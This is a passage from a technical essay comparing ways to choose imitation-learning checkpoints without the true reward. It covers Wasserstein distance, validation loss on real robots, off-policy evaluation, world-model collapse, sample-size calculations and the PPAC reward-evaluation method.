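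*ReGIL* (2026), another method for learning from a single demonstration, is also designed to keep its reward on a steady scale. It compares a short window of the agent's behaviour with a matching part of the demonstration and divides the result by the window's length. This makes rewards from different moments comparable, but it doesn't correct for a discriminator that changes during training.

Dong, Omori and Ross (2026), in *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, tested demonstration-based rewards on 32 benchmarks. When the agent learned only from stored data, rewarding proximity to the expert was enough. When the agent practised in the environment, the reward also had to account for timing by matching moments in the agent's episode to moments in the demonstration.

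TDIL's agents practise in the environment, and its reward adds up all the expert's states regardless of when the expert visited them. An agent could therefore earn reward for visiting the right states at the wrong time, which would improve its relative return. TDIL still matched the expert on all five robots, perhaps because its discriminator distinguishes forward moves from reversed ones, which captures some of the order. Walking and running are also repetitive, so being half a stride ahead of the expert does almost no harm. In a task with distinct stages, such as picking up a part before fitting it, the same mistake could be much more serious.

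## The view that distance from the demonstrations is the better guide

Raw return and relative return both depend on a learned reward. An alternative that doesn't is to measure how far the agent's behavior is from the expert's demonstrations and keep the checkpoint with the smallest distance. The demonstrations don't change during training, so a given distance means the same after two million steps as after one million. Researchers can also use this distance to compare runs that used different reward formulas, or to compare an adversarial agent with a cloned policy that has no learned reward.

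Like imitation learning in general, this approach assumes that the expert does well. But if an agent finds a better way to do the task than the expert, the improvement counts as distance from the demonstrations and makes the checkpoint look worse.

### Action error and Wasserstein distance

Action error is the cheapest measure, because the agent doesn't have to act in the environment:

1. Take a state from a demonstration and feed it to the policy.
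2. Compare the policy's action with the action the expert took there.
3. Square the difference for each motor and average over all motors and states.

The weakness of using distance from the demonstrations is that it treats all steps alike. Suppose a robot has one motor and a demonstration has 1,000 steps. A policy that is off by 0.5 in a single step has a mean squared error of 0.00025, while one that is off by 0.05 in every step has an error of 0.0025. If the single bad step is a landing, the first policy may fall over despite its much smaller error. Action error also doesn't measure what the policy does in states the expert never reached.

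Wasserstein distance compares the states the agent reaches with those the expert reached. If one pile of sand is divided equally among the expert's states and a pile of the same size among the agent's, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the sand has to move to turn one arrangement into the other. For example, if the expert visited positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line and the agent visited 0, 1, 2 and 2, a quarter of the sand has to move by 1, so the distance is 0.25.

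A robot's state has many coordinates, such as angles and speeds. Hussenot and colleagues rescale each one to a standard deviation of 1, then measure straight-line distance. Finding the best plan is slow, so they calculate an approximation, using 10 episodes per policy instead of the 50 they use for other measures.

Primal Wasserstein imitation learning (PWIL) trains the agent to reduce this distance. The best matching between the agent's steps and the expert's depends on the whole episode, but the agent needs a reward at every step. PWIL therefore matches each agent step to the nearest expert step not yet matched. Suppose the expert visits positions 0 and 3, and the agent visits 1 and then 0. PWIL matches 1 to 0 and then has to match 0 to 3, for an average distance of 2. The best matching pairs 1 with 3 and 0 with 0, for an average of 1. The distance PWIL calculates is an upper bound on the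 true distance and can be well above it. To choose a checkpoint, one can calculate the Wasserstein distance itself once the episode is over.

### A test on more than 10,000 agents

Hussenot and colleagues compared these measures on nine simulated tasks. Five were the MuJoCo robot tasks that Chiang and colleagues later used to test relative return. The other four came from Adroit, where a robot hand turns a pen, moves an object, opens a door or hammers a nail. The agents learned from 11 demonstrations on each MuJoCo task and 20 on each Adroit task, and the researchers held out five more for checking.

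They trained agents by behavioural cloning, adversarial imitation and PWIL. For each algorithm and task, they drew 100 random combinations of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and network size) for each of five random seeds. This gave 500 agents per algorithm and task, or 13,500 in total.

The test imitated how a user without the true reward would choose a policy. The researchers drew 25 of the 100 combinations at random, picked the final policy that scored best on one measure, and then looked up its true return. They repeated this 20 times for each seed. The measures included action error, Wasserstein distance, raw return and random network distillation. In random network distillation, one network learns to predict the output of another, randomly initialised network on the expert's states. Its predictions tend to be good in states like the expert's and worse elsewhere,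 so the prediction error indicates how unfamiliar the agent's states are.

Wasserstein distance did best for all three algorithms. When the researchers used it to choose the algorithm as well as the hyperparameters, the chosen policies averaged about the same true return as the expert on both the MuJoCo and Adroit tasks. Random network distillation worked well on MuJoCo, though less well than Wasserstein distance, and was weaker on Adroit.

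Selecting policies by action error worked less well than selecting them by Wasserstein distance, but the selected policies still reached at least 75% of the expert's score for some combinations of algorithm and task. Action error also favoured cloned policies even when they were clearly not the best, probably because cloning minimises action error directly. Raw return was usually worse still, except with PWIL on the MuJoCo tasks, where it did about as well as action error.

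Choosing hyperparameters without the true return can still hurt performance. On Adroit, all three algorithms scored much higher when the researchers used the true return than when they used any of the substitutes.

Hussenot and colleagues also tried choosing hyperparameters on similar tasks whose rewards are known. Results improved as they used more tasks, but even with every other task in the same set, they were worse than when hyperparameters were chosen by Wasserstein distance on the task of interest. Some hyperparameters transferred very badly. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert 1, adversarial imitation with hyperparameters chosen on Hopper scored 1.19 on Hopper, 0.54 on Walker2D and 0.06 on Humanoid.

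Their results support choosing hyperparameters by Wasserstein distance. Measuring it against the training demonstrations worked about as well as using held-out ones, so they suggest training on all the demonstrations. They also recommend comparing algorithms by how sensitive they are to hyperparameters and how well those transfer to new tasks. Reusing hyperparameters can still be worthwhile when tuning for every new task is impractical.

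### From hyperparameters to checkpoints

The main test chose between final policies from different runs rather than between checkpoints of one run. A second test comes closer to checkpoint selection. Hussenot and colleagues had measured every agent 20 times during training, so they repeated the selection with the partly trained policies included. With 25 runs, this gives 500 candidates instead of 25. Choosing by Wasserstein distance from the larger pool almost always led to a better policy, unless the task was already nearly solved. PWIL gained the most on Adroit. This is good evidence that the distance can identify an earlier policy that is better than the final ones, although the selected policy could come from any of the 25 runs.

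The known-reward approach did not work for choosing checkpoints. Stopping at the time that had worked best on other tasks almost always gave a worse result than training to the end.

In an appendix, Hussenot and colleagues tested how well each measure ranks policies from different stages of training. They calculated each measure's rank correlation with the true return, and how often it ranked a policy above 75% of the expert's score over one below that threshold. Wasserstein distance did best on both tests. However, they had first balanced the pool of policies so that true returns were spread evenly from bad to good. Returns of 500 and 4,000 are much easier to rank than returns of 3,800 and 4,000, and the final choice within a run is often between policies as close as the second pair.

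The case against raw return is also weaker within a single run. The adversarial runs used three reward formulas, including log D, which is never positive, and −log(1 − D), which is never negative. Any run using −log(1 − D) therefore has a higher return than any run using log D, however poor its imitation. For PWIL, the coefficient that scales the reward varied from 0.5 to 10. These settings stay fixed within a run, so some of raw return's poor performance probably comes from comparing runs with different reward scales. However, a discriminator that changes during training remains a problem within each run.

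### Points on either side of a wall

Wasserstein distance depends on how one measures the distance between two states, and straight-line distance ignores walls. Chiang and colleagues raised this objection after their grid-world agent got stuck on the wrong side of a barrier. They were discussing rewards, but the same problem can mislead someone choosing a checkpoint.

Suppose the expert walks through ten cells of a corridor to a goal. One checkpoint walks along a parallel corridor, one cell away behind a wall, and never reaches the goal. Another waits ten extra steps in the expert's first cell and then walks to the goal.

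| Checkpoint | Reaches the goal | Wasserstein distance from the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Walks behind the wall | No | 1.00 |
| Waits, then follows the expert's path | Yes | 2.25 |

The checkpoint behind the wall has the smaller distance from the demonstrations because every one of its states is one cell from an expert state. The successful checkpoint has a larger distance because it spends 11 of its 20 steps in the first cell, and many of those visits have to be moved along the corridor to match the expert's.

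A better description of the state can help. If the coordinates reflected the number of steps needed to walk between two places, the two sides of the wall would be far apart. A similar change is necessary when the agent sees camera images, because pixel differences are a poor measure of how similar two situations are. Hussenot and colleagues point to existing methods that turn images into more useful coordinates.

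Chiang and colleagues accept that better coordinates would reduce the problem, but they argue that finding good ones can take expert knowledge of each task and that those coordinates may not work in a new environment. Even with better coordinates, straight-line distance is still the same in both directions, including where the environment allows movement in only one.

How well distance from the demonstrations works as a guide depends on the task. Straight-line distance worked well in the 2021 study, even for opening doors and hammering nails, where a small gap between hand and object can decide the outcome. But in the single-demonstration tests by Chiang and colleagues, PWIL checkpoints chosen by Wasserstein distance had true returns 13–45% below the oracle's on average. The number of demonstrations may explain part of the difference. With only one, an agent that starts somewhere new can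 look far from the expert even when it is doing well.

### A divergence that training already estimates

Another way to avoid straight-line distance is to compare how likely the agent and the expert are to move from one state to the next. Boborzi and colleagues do this in SOIL-TDM, a method that learns from the expert's states without seeing its actions. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

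KL = average over the agent's episodes of the sum of [log p_agent(s′ | s) − log p_expert(s′ | s)]

Here p(s′ | s) is the probability of reaching state s′ immediately after state s. Suppose that, from a certain posture, the expert falls 10% of the time and the agent falls 50% of the time. That step contributes

0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.1) + 0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.9) = 0.51

The contribution is zero if both fall equally often. In the corridor example, walking behind the wall no longer looks good merely because the expert's path is nearby. The assessment depends on whether the expert would have made the same moves.

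The difficulty is that nobody knows these probabilities. For the expert, Boborzi and colleagues train a model on the demonstrations before the agent starts learning. They add random noise to the expert's states and gradually reduce it, which keeps the model from memorising a small number of recordings. For the agent, they use Bayes' rule:

p_agent(s′ | s) = p(s′ | s, a) × π(a | s) / π′(a | s′, s)

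The first term is the probability that action a leads to s′. The policy π gives the probability of choosing a, and π′ gives the probability that a was the action taken, given the states before and after it. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The agent acts and stores what happened.
2. Two networks learn from the stored steps to estimate p(s′ | s, a) and π′.
3. The reward for each step is −log p(s′ | s, a) + log π′(a | s′, s) + log p_expert(s′ | s).
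4. The policy learns to collect this reward while keeping its actions varied.

The KL divergence is available during training because the method already needs all of its parts. It equals the negative of the sum of the learned reward and a bonus for varied actions. This measure therefore still uses a learned reward, but one whose total has a known meaning.

Adversarial training has no equally convenient number, because the policy and the discriminator train against each other. Adversarial networks have a standard convergence measure, the duality gap, but Boborzi and colleagues explain that it is hard to use here because it requires gradients through the environment. In SOIL-TDM, every update is meant to lower the same divergence. They prove that this leads to a minimum given enough data and good enough models.

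In practice, the estimate can be far off. A true KL divergence is never negative, but Boborzi and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate can be. It adds and subtracts learned quantities with values of around 50 to 100, and the errors accumulate over an average of about 500 steps. Users therefore can't judge from the estimate how close a policy is to the expert, though it may still rank checkpoints correctly. The expert model is frozen, but the other two networks keep changing, so some of the difference between two checkpoints' scores may come from changes in those networks.

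Boborzi and colleagues compared SOIL-TDM with three other methods on simulated robots. OPOLO is the adversarial method whose blind selection was erratic. f-IRL learns a reward by reducing a divergence between the states the agent and the expert visit. FORM is the most similar to SOIL-TDM and models the agent's state transitions directly.

| Method | Blind selection by | Result under blind selection |
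|---|---|---|
| SOIL-TDM | Lowest estimated KL divergence | Matched or beat the others in all but three settings |
| OPOLO | Lowest policy loss, or highest learned reward over ten rounds | True returns varied widely |
| f-IRL | Lowest estimated Jensen–Shannon divergence over ten rounds | True returns varied widely |
| FORM | Highest learned reward | Steadier, but generally lower with one or two demonstrations |

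The three exceptions were Humanoid with two and four demonstrations and Walker2D with two. Under oracle selection, SOIL-TDM was still competitive with or better than the other methods, but its advantage was clearest when the true reward was hidden. One would expect this if SOIL-TDM's divergence is a good guide for choosing checkpoints.

But the comparison changes both the training method and the selection measure. SOIL-TDM's policies may vary less, which would make almost any choice of checkpoint safe. Separating the two effects would require choosing SOIL-TDM's checkpoints by several measures and comparing the results. The experiment is also small. Each setting has three runs of ten test episodes, which give a fair idea of how good the three policies are but test the selection measure only three times.

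The f-IRL result weakens the view that distance is the better guide. Jensen–Shannon divergence also measures distance from the expert, by comparing the agent's states and the expert's states each with an equal mixture of the two, yet the policies chosen with it still varied widely. A distance is useful only if it can be estimated well, which is hard when the distributions are complicated and there are only a few recordings.

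Policy loss is a weaker guide because its meaning depends on the algorithm. It estimates the KL divergence in SOIL-TDM and is the error on the expert's actions in behavioural cloning. In most adversarial methods it depends on a second network's prediction of future learned reward, so it can fall because that prediction has risen, even if the policy is no better.

### Validation loss on real robots

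Cloned robot policies usually have no learned reward or discriminator, so researchers often choose among them by validation loss, the training loss computed on held-out demonstrations. Several studies from 2026 compare this loss, or the action error on the same demonstrations, with how often the robot completes its task.

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, tested 82 policies in 930 trials of a robot arm picking up a green ball and dropping it in a basket. There were four types of policy, trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations. Within each type, policies with lower action error succeeded more often, with rank correlations from −0.23 to −0.88. But these correlations were no stronger than the number of demonstrations alone would produce. Among policies trained on the same demonstrations with different random seeds, action error did not predict which would do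 better.

Action error was a worse guide for comparing types of policy. With 200 demonstrations, the types with lower error generally succeeded less often, and the type with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 trials. This is partly because Cowling compared some policies' actions further into the future than others', and errors grow with time. The main reason is that many policies never moved the arm. The demonstrations began with a short pause before the person moved the arm, and keeping still is the correct action in those frames, so a policy that never starts scores well on them.

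For one of the types, Cowling removed the pauses and retrained four of the policies. Success rose from 2 of 40 trials to 34 of 70, while the validation scores became slightly worse, though the held-out frames also changed, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Four versions of another type, a small pretrained model called SmolVLA, were trained on the same 200 demonstrations. Each version had ten trials, and they started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of them respectively, although their action errors differed by only about 1%. In the SmolVLA trials where the arm did move, lower action error was a good sign of success, with a rank correlation of −0.81.

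Validation loss can also get worse when action error does not. Three of the four types generate actions by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. Their loss measures how well they restore demonstrations corrupted with many different levels of noise, not how good the final action is. Cowling followed two of these types, Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, through training. Their validation loss rose to between two and five times its starting value, while action error stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Stopping at the lowest validation loss would have ended each of these runs after 10% of the planned training.

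Cowling considers action error a sound way to decide when to stop training, but not to choose between checkpoints whose error has already levelled off. The advice on stopping is plausible but untested, because the study tested only the final checkpoint of each run on the robot. The study also covers only one task on one arm, under dimmer light than in the demonstrations.

Action error may work better if it is measured only during the parts of a demonstration that need precision, such as grasping or inserting an object. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to find these parts, and allows for small differences in timing when measuring the error. Across 27 simulated policies, the rank correlation with success improved from −0.61 for ordinary action error to −0.87. Among three model designs, selecting by this measure gave the best one, while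 selecting by ordinary error gave one that succeeded 26 percentage points less often.

They also compared five checkpoints saved between 20,000 and 100,000 training steps, and ordinary action error ranked all five correctly. In the 80 runs by Kim and colleagues, by contrast, the checkpoint with the lowest error was never the best. However, five widely spaced checkpoints are easier to rank than twelve, and if success simply rose with training, keeping the last one would have worked just as well.

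Other results are mixed too. *WorldToken* (2026) compared 50 policies on simulated household tasks and found that lower action error usually goes with more success but doesn't guarantee it. *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026) tested 67 measures on a real robot hand. In one comparison, the best validation loss had almost no correlation (0.08) with how often the hand inserted an object after picking it up.

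All of these scores use the expert's recorded states, so they are evidence against relying on action error rather than against Wasserstein distance. An arm that never moves stays in one pose, so its states would be far from the demonstrations. But measuring that distance requires running the policy on the robot, and the person who resets the objects between trials can usually see whether the ball is in the basket. Wasserstein distance is more useful in simulation, where extra episodes are easy to run, or on tasks where success is hard to judge by eye.

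## The view that some true evaluation is always needed

The measures discussed so far all come from training or from the demonstrations. Sceptics argue that no such measure is enough to certify a checkpoint, so the user has to do at least some evaluation with the true return.

Suppose an expert drives a warehouse robot quickly and without bumping the shelves. After training, one checkpoint is as fast as the expert but bumps the shelves, while another is gentle but slow. Which one is better depends on whether the designer cares mostly about speed or mostly about damage. The demonstrations, the learned reward and every training curve are the same either way, so no calculation from them can guarantee the right choice, though it may support a good guess. A checkpoint that was both fast and gentle would be a safe choice under either priority, so the problem is worst when every candidate falls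 short of the expert.

### Estimating the return from old data

Off-policy evaluation estimates a new policy's true return without running it, using episodes recorded while a different policy was acting. For example, a hospital could use records of its doctors' treatment decisions and their patients' outcomes to estimate how well a new treatment policy would have done.

Importance sampling does this by reweighting the recorded episodes. Episodes that the new policy would have produced more often count for more:

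weight = product over all steps of (new policy's probability of the action / old policy's probability of the action)

The average of weight × return is then an unbiased estimate of the new policy's return. But because the weight is a product over all the steps in an episode, it can vary widely when episodes are long. Suppose the old policy chose equally between two actions, A and B, and the new one chooses A 60% of the time. Each A multiplies the weight by 1.2 and each B by 0.8. The average weight stays at 1, but the average squared weight grows by 4% per step, reaching about 50 after 100 steps and about 10¹⁷ after 1,000. In a 1,000-step walking task, the estimate would depend almost entirely on episodes so rare that the log is very unlikely to contain any.

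Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, describe this variance as exponential in the length of the task, which limits the method to short tasks. Dividing by the sum of the weights reduces the variance but adds a bias. Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues point out in *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* that with a single recorded episode, this version's estimate equals that episode's return, whatever the new policy is.

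Fitted Q evaluation avoids the product by training a network to predict the total reward that follows an action if the new policy chooses every action after it. The training target for each recorded step is the reward received plus the network's prediction for the next state. Model-based evaluation instead learns a simulator from the data and runs the new policy in it.

Both methods have their own settings, such as the network's size and learning rate, and these can strongly affect the estimate. Liu, Zhao and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because someone who uses off-policy evaluation to choose the settings for training still needs another way to choose the settings for off-policy evaluation.

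Fitted Q evaluation can also rank policies badly on ordinary data. In *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) trained 90 policies on recorded Atari games, varying the number of training steps and one other setting. They estimated each policy's return on five datasets. The estimates were only weakly related to the true returns, although nobody had designed the data to be difficult. Choosing among these policies is similar to checkpoint selection, since they differed partly in how long they had trained.

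Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, picking the best policy is no easier than estimating every policy's return. Suppose a policy's return lies between 0 and 1,000, and someone has a reliable method for choosing the better of two policies. They can build a new task that starts with a choice between a fixed reward of 500 and playing the original task with the policy in question. If the method picks the fixed reward, the policy's return is below about 500, and they can try a fixed reward of 250 next. Ten such comparisons narrow the return down to within about one point.

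Any selection method that needed little data could therefore be turned into an estimation method that needed little data. But in the worst case, the number of episodes needed for estimation grows at least as fast as A^(H−1), where A is the number of actions and H the number of steps. With four actions and 20 steps, A^(H−1) is about 270 billion. Real tasks can be much easier. For example, if all the candidates are equally good, any choice will do. Fitted Q evaluation also has good guarantees when the data covers what every candidate would do and the network can represent the values. The proof shows that some assumption of this kind is necessary.

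### Choosing among the estimates

Liu, Zhao and colleagues try to avoid this circularity by choosing between the evaluation methods' results. Their method, LSTD-Tournament, starts with several candidate value functions for the same policy, which might come from fitted Q evaluation with different settings. A correct value function Q should satisfy the Bellman equation, meaning that the current value equals, on average, the reward plus the discounted value of what comes next.

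Choosing the candidate with the smallest average squared mismatch across recorded steps is biased when outcomes are random. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0, with no immediate reward or discounting. The action's correct value is 5, but every recorded step shows a mismatch of 5, so the correct function gets a squared error of 25.

LSTD-Tournament averages before it removes the sign, which lets the random mismatches cancel:

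score of Qᵢ = largest value, over all candidates Qₖ, of |average of Qₖ × (Qᵢ now − reward − discounted Qᵢ next)|

The method selects the candidate with the lowest score. Multiplying by each candidate in turn helps catch a function that is too high in some states and too low in others, because those mismatches might otherwise cancel out. Halving the error takes about four times as much data, compared with 16 times for BVFT, the earlier method it builds on.

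In the experiments, the candidates came from 15 versions of Hopper with different gravity or different amounts of noise. The policies to evaluate were 15 checkpoints from ordinary reinforcement learning. Each dataset had only 3,200 steps. LSTD-Tournament was reliable throughout, while some other methods occasionally beat it but did extremely badly when the true gravity or noise changed. LSTD-Tournament also generally outperformed more complicated methods that had access to the simulators, which surprised the researchers.

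This is progress on a narrower problem than choosing a checkpoint. The experiments measured how accurately the chosen function predicted each policy's return, not whether the predictions identified the best policy. The main tests also included the true environment among the 15 candidates. When the researchers left it out, errors rose for every method as the remaining candidates became less similar to it, so someone still has to supply a candidate close to the true environment.

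How the user divides the data also matters. Nie and colleagues found that relying on a single division into training and validation data often leads to a poor choice of policy, because the few successful episodes may all end up in the same set. They therefore repeat the division at random, average the estimates, pick the best combination of algorithm and settings, and retrain it on all the data. On simulated treatment of 1,000 sepsis patients, using five random divisions gave an average return of 6.75, compared with 7.86 for the best policy. Ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which leaves less data for each validation, gave −1.92. However, retraining produces a new policy and leaves no data to test it on.

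These off-policy methods can't be applied directly in imitation learning, because they need the true reward of each recorded step, which demonstrations lack. A learned reward could be used instead, but then even a perfect off-policy estimate would give only the checkpoint's return under the learned reward. A person could also watch the recorded episodes and mark each as a success or failure. This would supply true rewards, but it would itself be a form of the true evaluation that sceptics recommend.

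### A world model that got worse as its predictions improved

Offline signals can mislead even when the data includes true rewards. *Predicting Closed-Loop Performance of Latent World Models* (Smolyanskiy, 2026) studies recurrent state-space models, networks that keep a running summary of the past and predict future observations and rewards. An agent can plan with such a world model or train a policy inside it.

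The task was LunarLander, in which a simulated spacecraft must land softly on a pad. Smolyanskiy trained a world model on 872 episodes flown by people and saved 100 checkpoints. A planner then used each checkpoint to fly 20 real episodes. Averaged over neighbouring checkpoints, the return peaked at +153 after 310 epochs (passes through the data) and collapsed after about 380, even though the model's validation loss and multi-step prediction errors kept falling.

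| World model chosen by | Epoch | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Highest smoothed true return (oracle) | 310 | +153.0 |
| Lowest validation loss | 470 | +79.3 |
| Lowest error in observations 25 steps ahead | 495 | +55.9 |
| Highest sensitivity to the agent's actions | 485 | +15.6 |
| Lowest error in total reward over 25 steps | 460 | +2.9 |

An average over 20 episodes has a standard error of roughly 20 to 25 points here, so the exact order of the last four rows is not very reliable. But the loss is large in every row, and the error in predicted reward did worst, even though it sounds like the most relevant measure.

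Smolyanskiy originally proposed a different signal, the Reward Observability Fraction. The world model's internal state consists of 272 numbers. Changing that state in some directions alters the observations the model predicts, while changing it in others has almost no effect on them. The fraction measures how much of the predicted reward's sensitivity lies in the directions that affect observations:

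fraction = (squared length of the reward gradient's observable part) / (squared length of the whole gradient)

If the state consists of two numbers, the observations depend only on the first, and the reward is the sum of both numbers, the fraction is 1/2. In LunarLander, the current observation and action explain only about 29% of the variation in reward, so a good model has to keep other information too. A low fraction seemed to indicate that a model kept this information. In the original run, the fraction had a rank correlation of −0.71 with the smoothed return, the strongest correlation among 40 metrics. A score combining the fraction with three other metrics chose a world model from the best part of training.

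A revised version of the study withdraws the claim that the fraction can choose checkpoints. Across eight LunarLander runs, its rank correlation with the return varied from −0.55 to +0.32, so whether a low value indicated a better or worse checkpoint depended on the run. The fraction also depends on arbitrary units. In the example with two numbers, multiplying the first by three changes the fraction from 1/2 to 1/10, although the model makes exactly the same predictions. Recomputing the fraction for the same checkpoints with half as many sampled states gave values that correlated only 0.50 with the originals.

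Smolyanskiy then screened 27 offline metrics, each summarised over a run by its average, final value, largest fall and overall trend. None of the 108 summaries passed. A fixed rule for detecting collapse missed seven collapses. These failures make the original result easier to understand, because the best correlation among 40 metrics in a single run can look impressive by luck.

After choosing a world model, one must also choose a checkpoint of the policy trained inside it. Smolyanskiy trained policies in nine of the world models, saved 20 checkpoints of each policy, and flew 100 real episodes with every checkpoint. The world model from epoch 100 produced the policy with the highest average return, +223.3, but that policy had one disastrous episode with a return below −100. The safest checkpoint from the same world model, meaning the one with the highest return in its worst episode, averaged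 only +65.0. With the world model from epoch 280, the best policy averaged +217.5 and the safest +191.3. Someone who wants reliable landings should prefer epoch 280, but epoch 100 looks better if only the best averages are compared.

True evaluation has its own errors. Like any oracle mark, the best average is partly luck. For example, the policy that averaged +217.5 on the episodes used to select it averaged +189.5 on new ones. Seeing no disasters is also weak evidence, because a policy that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 episodes without failing. Smolyanskiy still concludes that the practical answer is to use a small number of real episodes.

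### Shortlists and sample sizes

For each world model, comparing the 20 policy checkpoints took 2,000 real episodes, more than twice the 872 used for training. Fewer episodes are needed if a blind measure, such as relative return or Wasserstein distance, first narrows the candidates to a shortlist and only those are run. Five finalists with 50 episodes each need 250 episodes. The blind measure doesn't have to rank the best checkpoint first, as long as it gets a good one onto the shortlist. It helps to start every finalist from the same positions, so that none gets an easier set, and to run the winner on new episodes before trusting its score.

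How many episodes the finalists need depends on how close they are. Suppose one checkpoint succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%. A standard approximation for the number of episodes per checkpoint is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2] / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 196

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference between equally good checkpoints to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the real difference here. The comparison therefore takes about 200 episodes per checkpoint, or 400 in total. Separating 85% from 90% takes about 680 per checkpoint.

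A user who only wants to pick the better checkpoint, and doesn't need to prove that it is better, can manage with fewer:

| Episodes per checkpoint | Approximate chance of picking the 90% checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 10 | 73% |
| 20 | 81% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 98% |

With ten episodes each, the worse checkpoint scores higher about 16% of the time, and the two tie about 21% of the time (in the table, a coin toss breaks ties). Many robot studies run about this many episodes per policy. Cowling's 930 trials, for instance, came to about 11 per policy. Such small tests can still detect an arm that never moves, because a checkpoint that succeeds 80% of the time would almost never fail ten times in a row.

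If nobody can write down the true reward but people can recognise good behaviour, they can watch pairs of episodes from two finalists and say which they prefer. By the same standards, establishing a preference takes about 190 pairs if people favour the better checkpoint 60% of the time, but only about 47 if they favour it 70% of the time. Comparisons only rank the checkpoints, and the preferred one may still be too poor to use, so the judges should also say whether each episode was acceptable.

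### Testing the learned reward on policies in a known order

Another compromise is to test the learned reward instead of the checkpoints. If somebody has a series of policies that run from bad to good, a trustworthy reward should rank them in that order. Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, build such a series from pairs of recorded episodes, one preferred and one rejected. They assume that the preferred episodes come from an optimal expert. The procedure is:

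1. Learn from the preferred episodes how valuable each action is if the expert takes over afterwards.
2. Clone the behaviour in the rejected episodes to get the worst policy.
3. Shift that policy a little towards the more valuable actions, and repeat until it behaves like the expert.
4. Run the policies from the recorded starting positions and rank them by their total learned reward.
5. Calculate the rank correlation between this ranking and the order in which the policies were made.

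The average correlation is called the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC). It is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for a reversed order. With five policies, swapping two adjacent policies in the order gives 0.9. Wang and colleagues prove that every shift in the third step improves the policy if the action values from the first step are exact.

They tested it on DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent needs a key to reach the goal, and on HalfCheetah:

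| Reward being tested | DoorKey | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward plus a small bonus for an unrelated goal | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| True reward plus a large bonus for an unrelated goal | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant (DoorKey) or random (HalfCheetah) | −0.94 | −0.93 |

PPAC is much more sensitive than an existing measure based on pairwise preferences, which gave a perfect score to every reward except the useless ones in the last row. The scores near −1 in that row are odd, though, because a reward that carries no information should score near zero. A possible explanation in DoorKey is that better agents finish sooner and so collect less of a constant reward. That wouldn't explain HalfCheetah, where episodes normally have a fixed length.

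Wang and colleagues also tried using checkpoints from an adversarial imitation run as the ordered series, assuming that later checkpoints are better. On HalfCheetah, the true reward scored 0.98 and the reward with the large unrelated bonus scored 0.95, so this version barely distinguished between them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the checkpoints were too similar in quality.

PPAC needs no true rewards, so it is easy to run, but it isn't a true evaluation. It relies on learned action values instead of the learned reward, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that with little data these values can be wrong enough to make the ordering wrong. They also describe a high score as necessary but not sufficient, because it covers only situations like those in the recordings. They mostly tested hand-made variations on the true reward, not discriminators, which change during training and would require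 the user to repeat the test at each checkpoint. PPAC is probably most useful for rejecting a learned reward before anyone relies on it, because there is little reason to trust a reward to rank two good policies if it can't rank a good one above a bad one.

### When nobody can run the test

The obvious objection to this view is that some users can't run even a few true episodes. Nie and colleagues point to treating sepsis and tutoring children, where trying out a policy takes time and effort and may do harm. They say that in most real settings, users must choose a policy using past data alone. It would be irresponsible, for example, to treat 400 patients just to find out which of two checkpoints saves 90% of them rather than 80%.

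Some methods partly avoid this problem. A user can run any number of episodes in a simulator, but the returns are only as accurate as the simulator. A hospital could also let the policy make recommendations while doctors make the decisions. This is safer, but it mainly measures how often the policy agrees with the doctors, which is a form of action error.

Hospital records include what happened to the patients, so off-policy evaluation is possible, though difficult. Someone with a single recording of a rare operation is in the worst position, with neither logged rewards nor a safe way to experiment. For that person, requiring true evaluation means not using the policy at all. That may well be right for surgery. When the stakes are lower and someone has to choose anyway, they must rely on a substitute, preferably one that has worked on similar tasks where researchers could check the result.

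## Do errors in the learned reward cancel?

The case for relative return depends on the discriminator's errors changing the agent's total and the expert's total in the same proportion. Chiang and colleagues argue this in words but don't derive it. Simple algebra, which isn't in their paper, shows which errors cancel.

Let A be the agent's total and E the expert's total under an accurate version of the learned reward. Suppose the current version multiplies the reward for every step by c and then adds a constant b. It also gives the agent x extra points in states that the expert never visits. Then

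agent's total = c × A + b × (steps in the agent's episode) + x

expert's total = c × E + b × (steps in the demonstration)

All three errors can change between checkpoints. The ratio removes c, but equals A / E only if b and x are zero or happen to offset each other.

### When the expert's total is constant or negative

If the learned reward is frozen and the expert's total reward is positive, dividing each checkpoint's total by the expert's total, or subtracting the expert's total from it, doesn't change the order of the checkpoints.

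If the expert's total is negative, dividing by it reverses the order of the checkpoints. This can happen with the reward log D, which is never positive. If the expert's total is −700 and two checkpoints have −900 and −1,400, the one with −900 is better, but the ratios are 1.29 and 2.00, so the worse checkpoint has the higher ratio. Choosing the lowest ratio would fix this as long as the expert's total stays negative. TDIL doesn't have this problem because its reward adds up outputs between 0 and 1, but other methods might.

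The mixed formula log D − log(1 − D) causes more trouble because it can take either sign. With a fully trained discriminator it equals log(e/a), where e and a are the expert's and the agent's shares of steps on a given state and action. The expert's average is then zero or positive, and the agent's is zero or negative. Take again an expert that divides its time equally between behaviours A and B:

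| Agent's time on A / B | Agent's mean reward | Expert's mean reward | Ratio | Difference (agent − expert) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | −0.368 | 0.511 | −0.72 | −0.88 |
| 60 / 40 | −0.0201 | 0.0204 | −0.99 | −0.04 |
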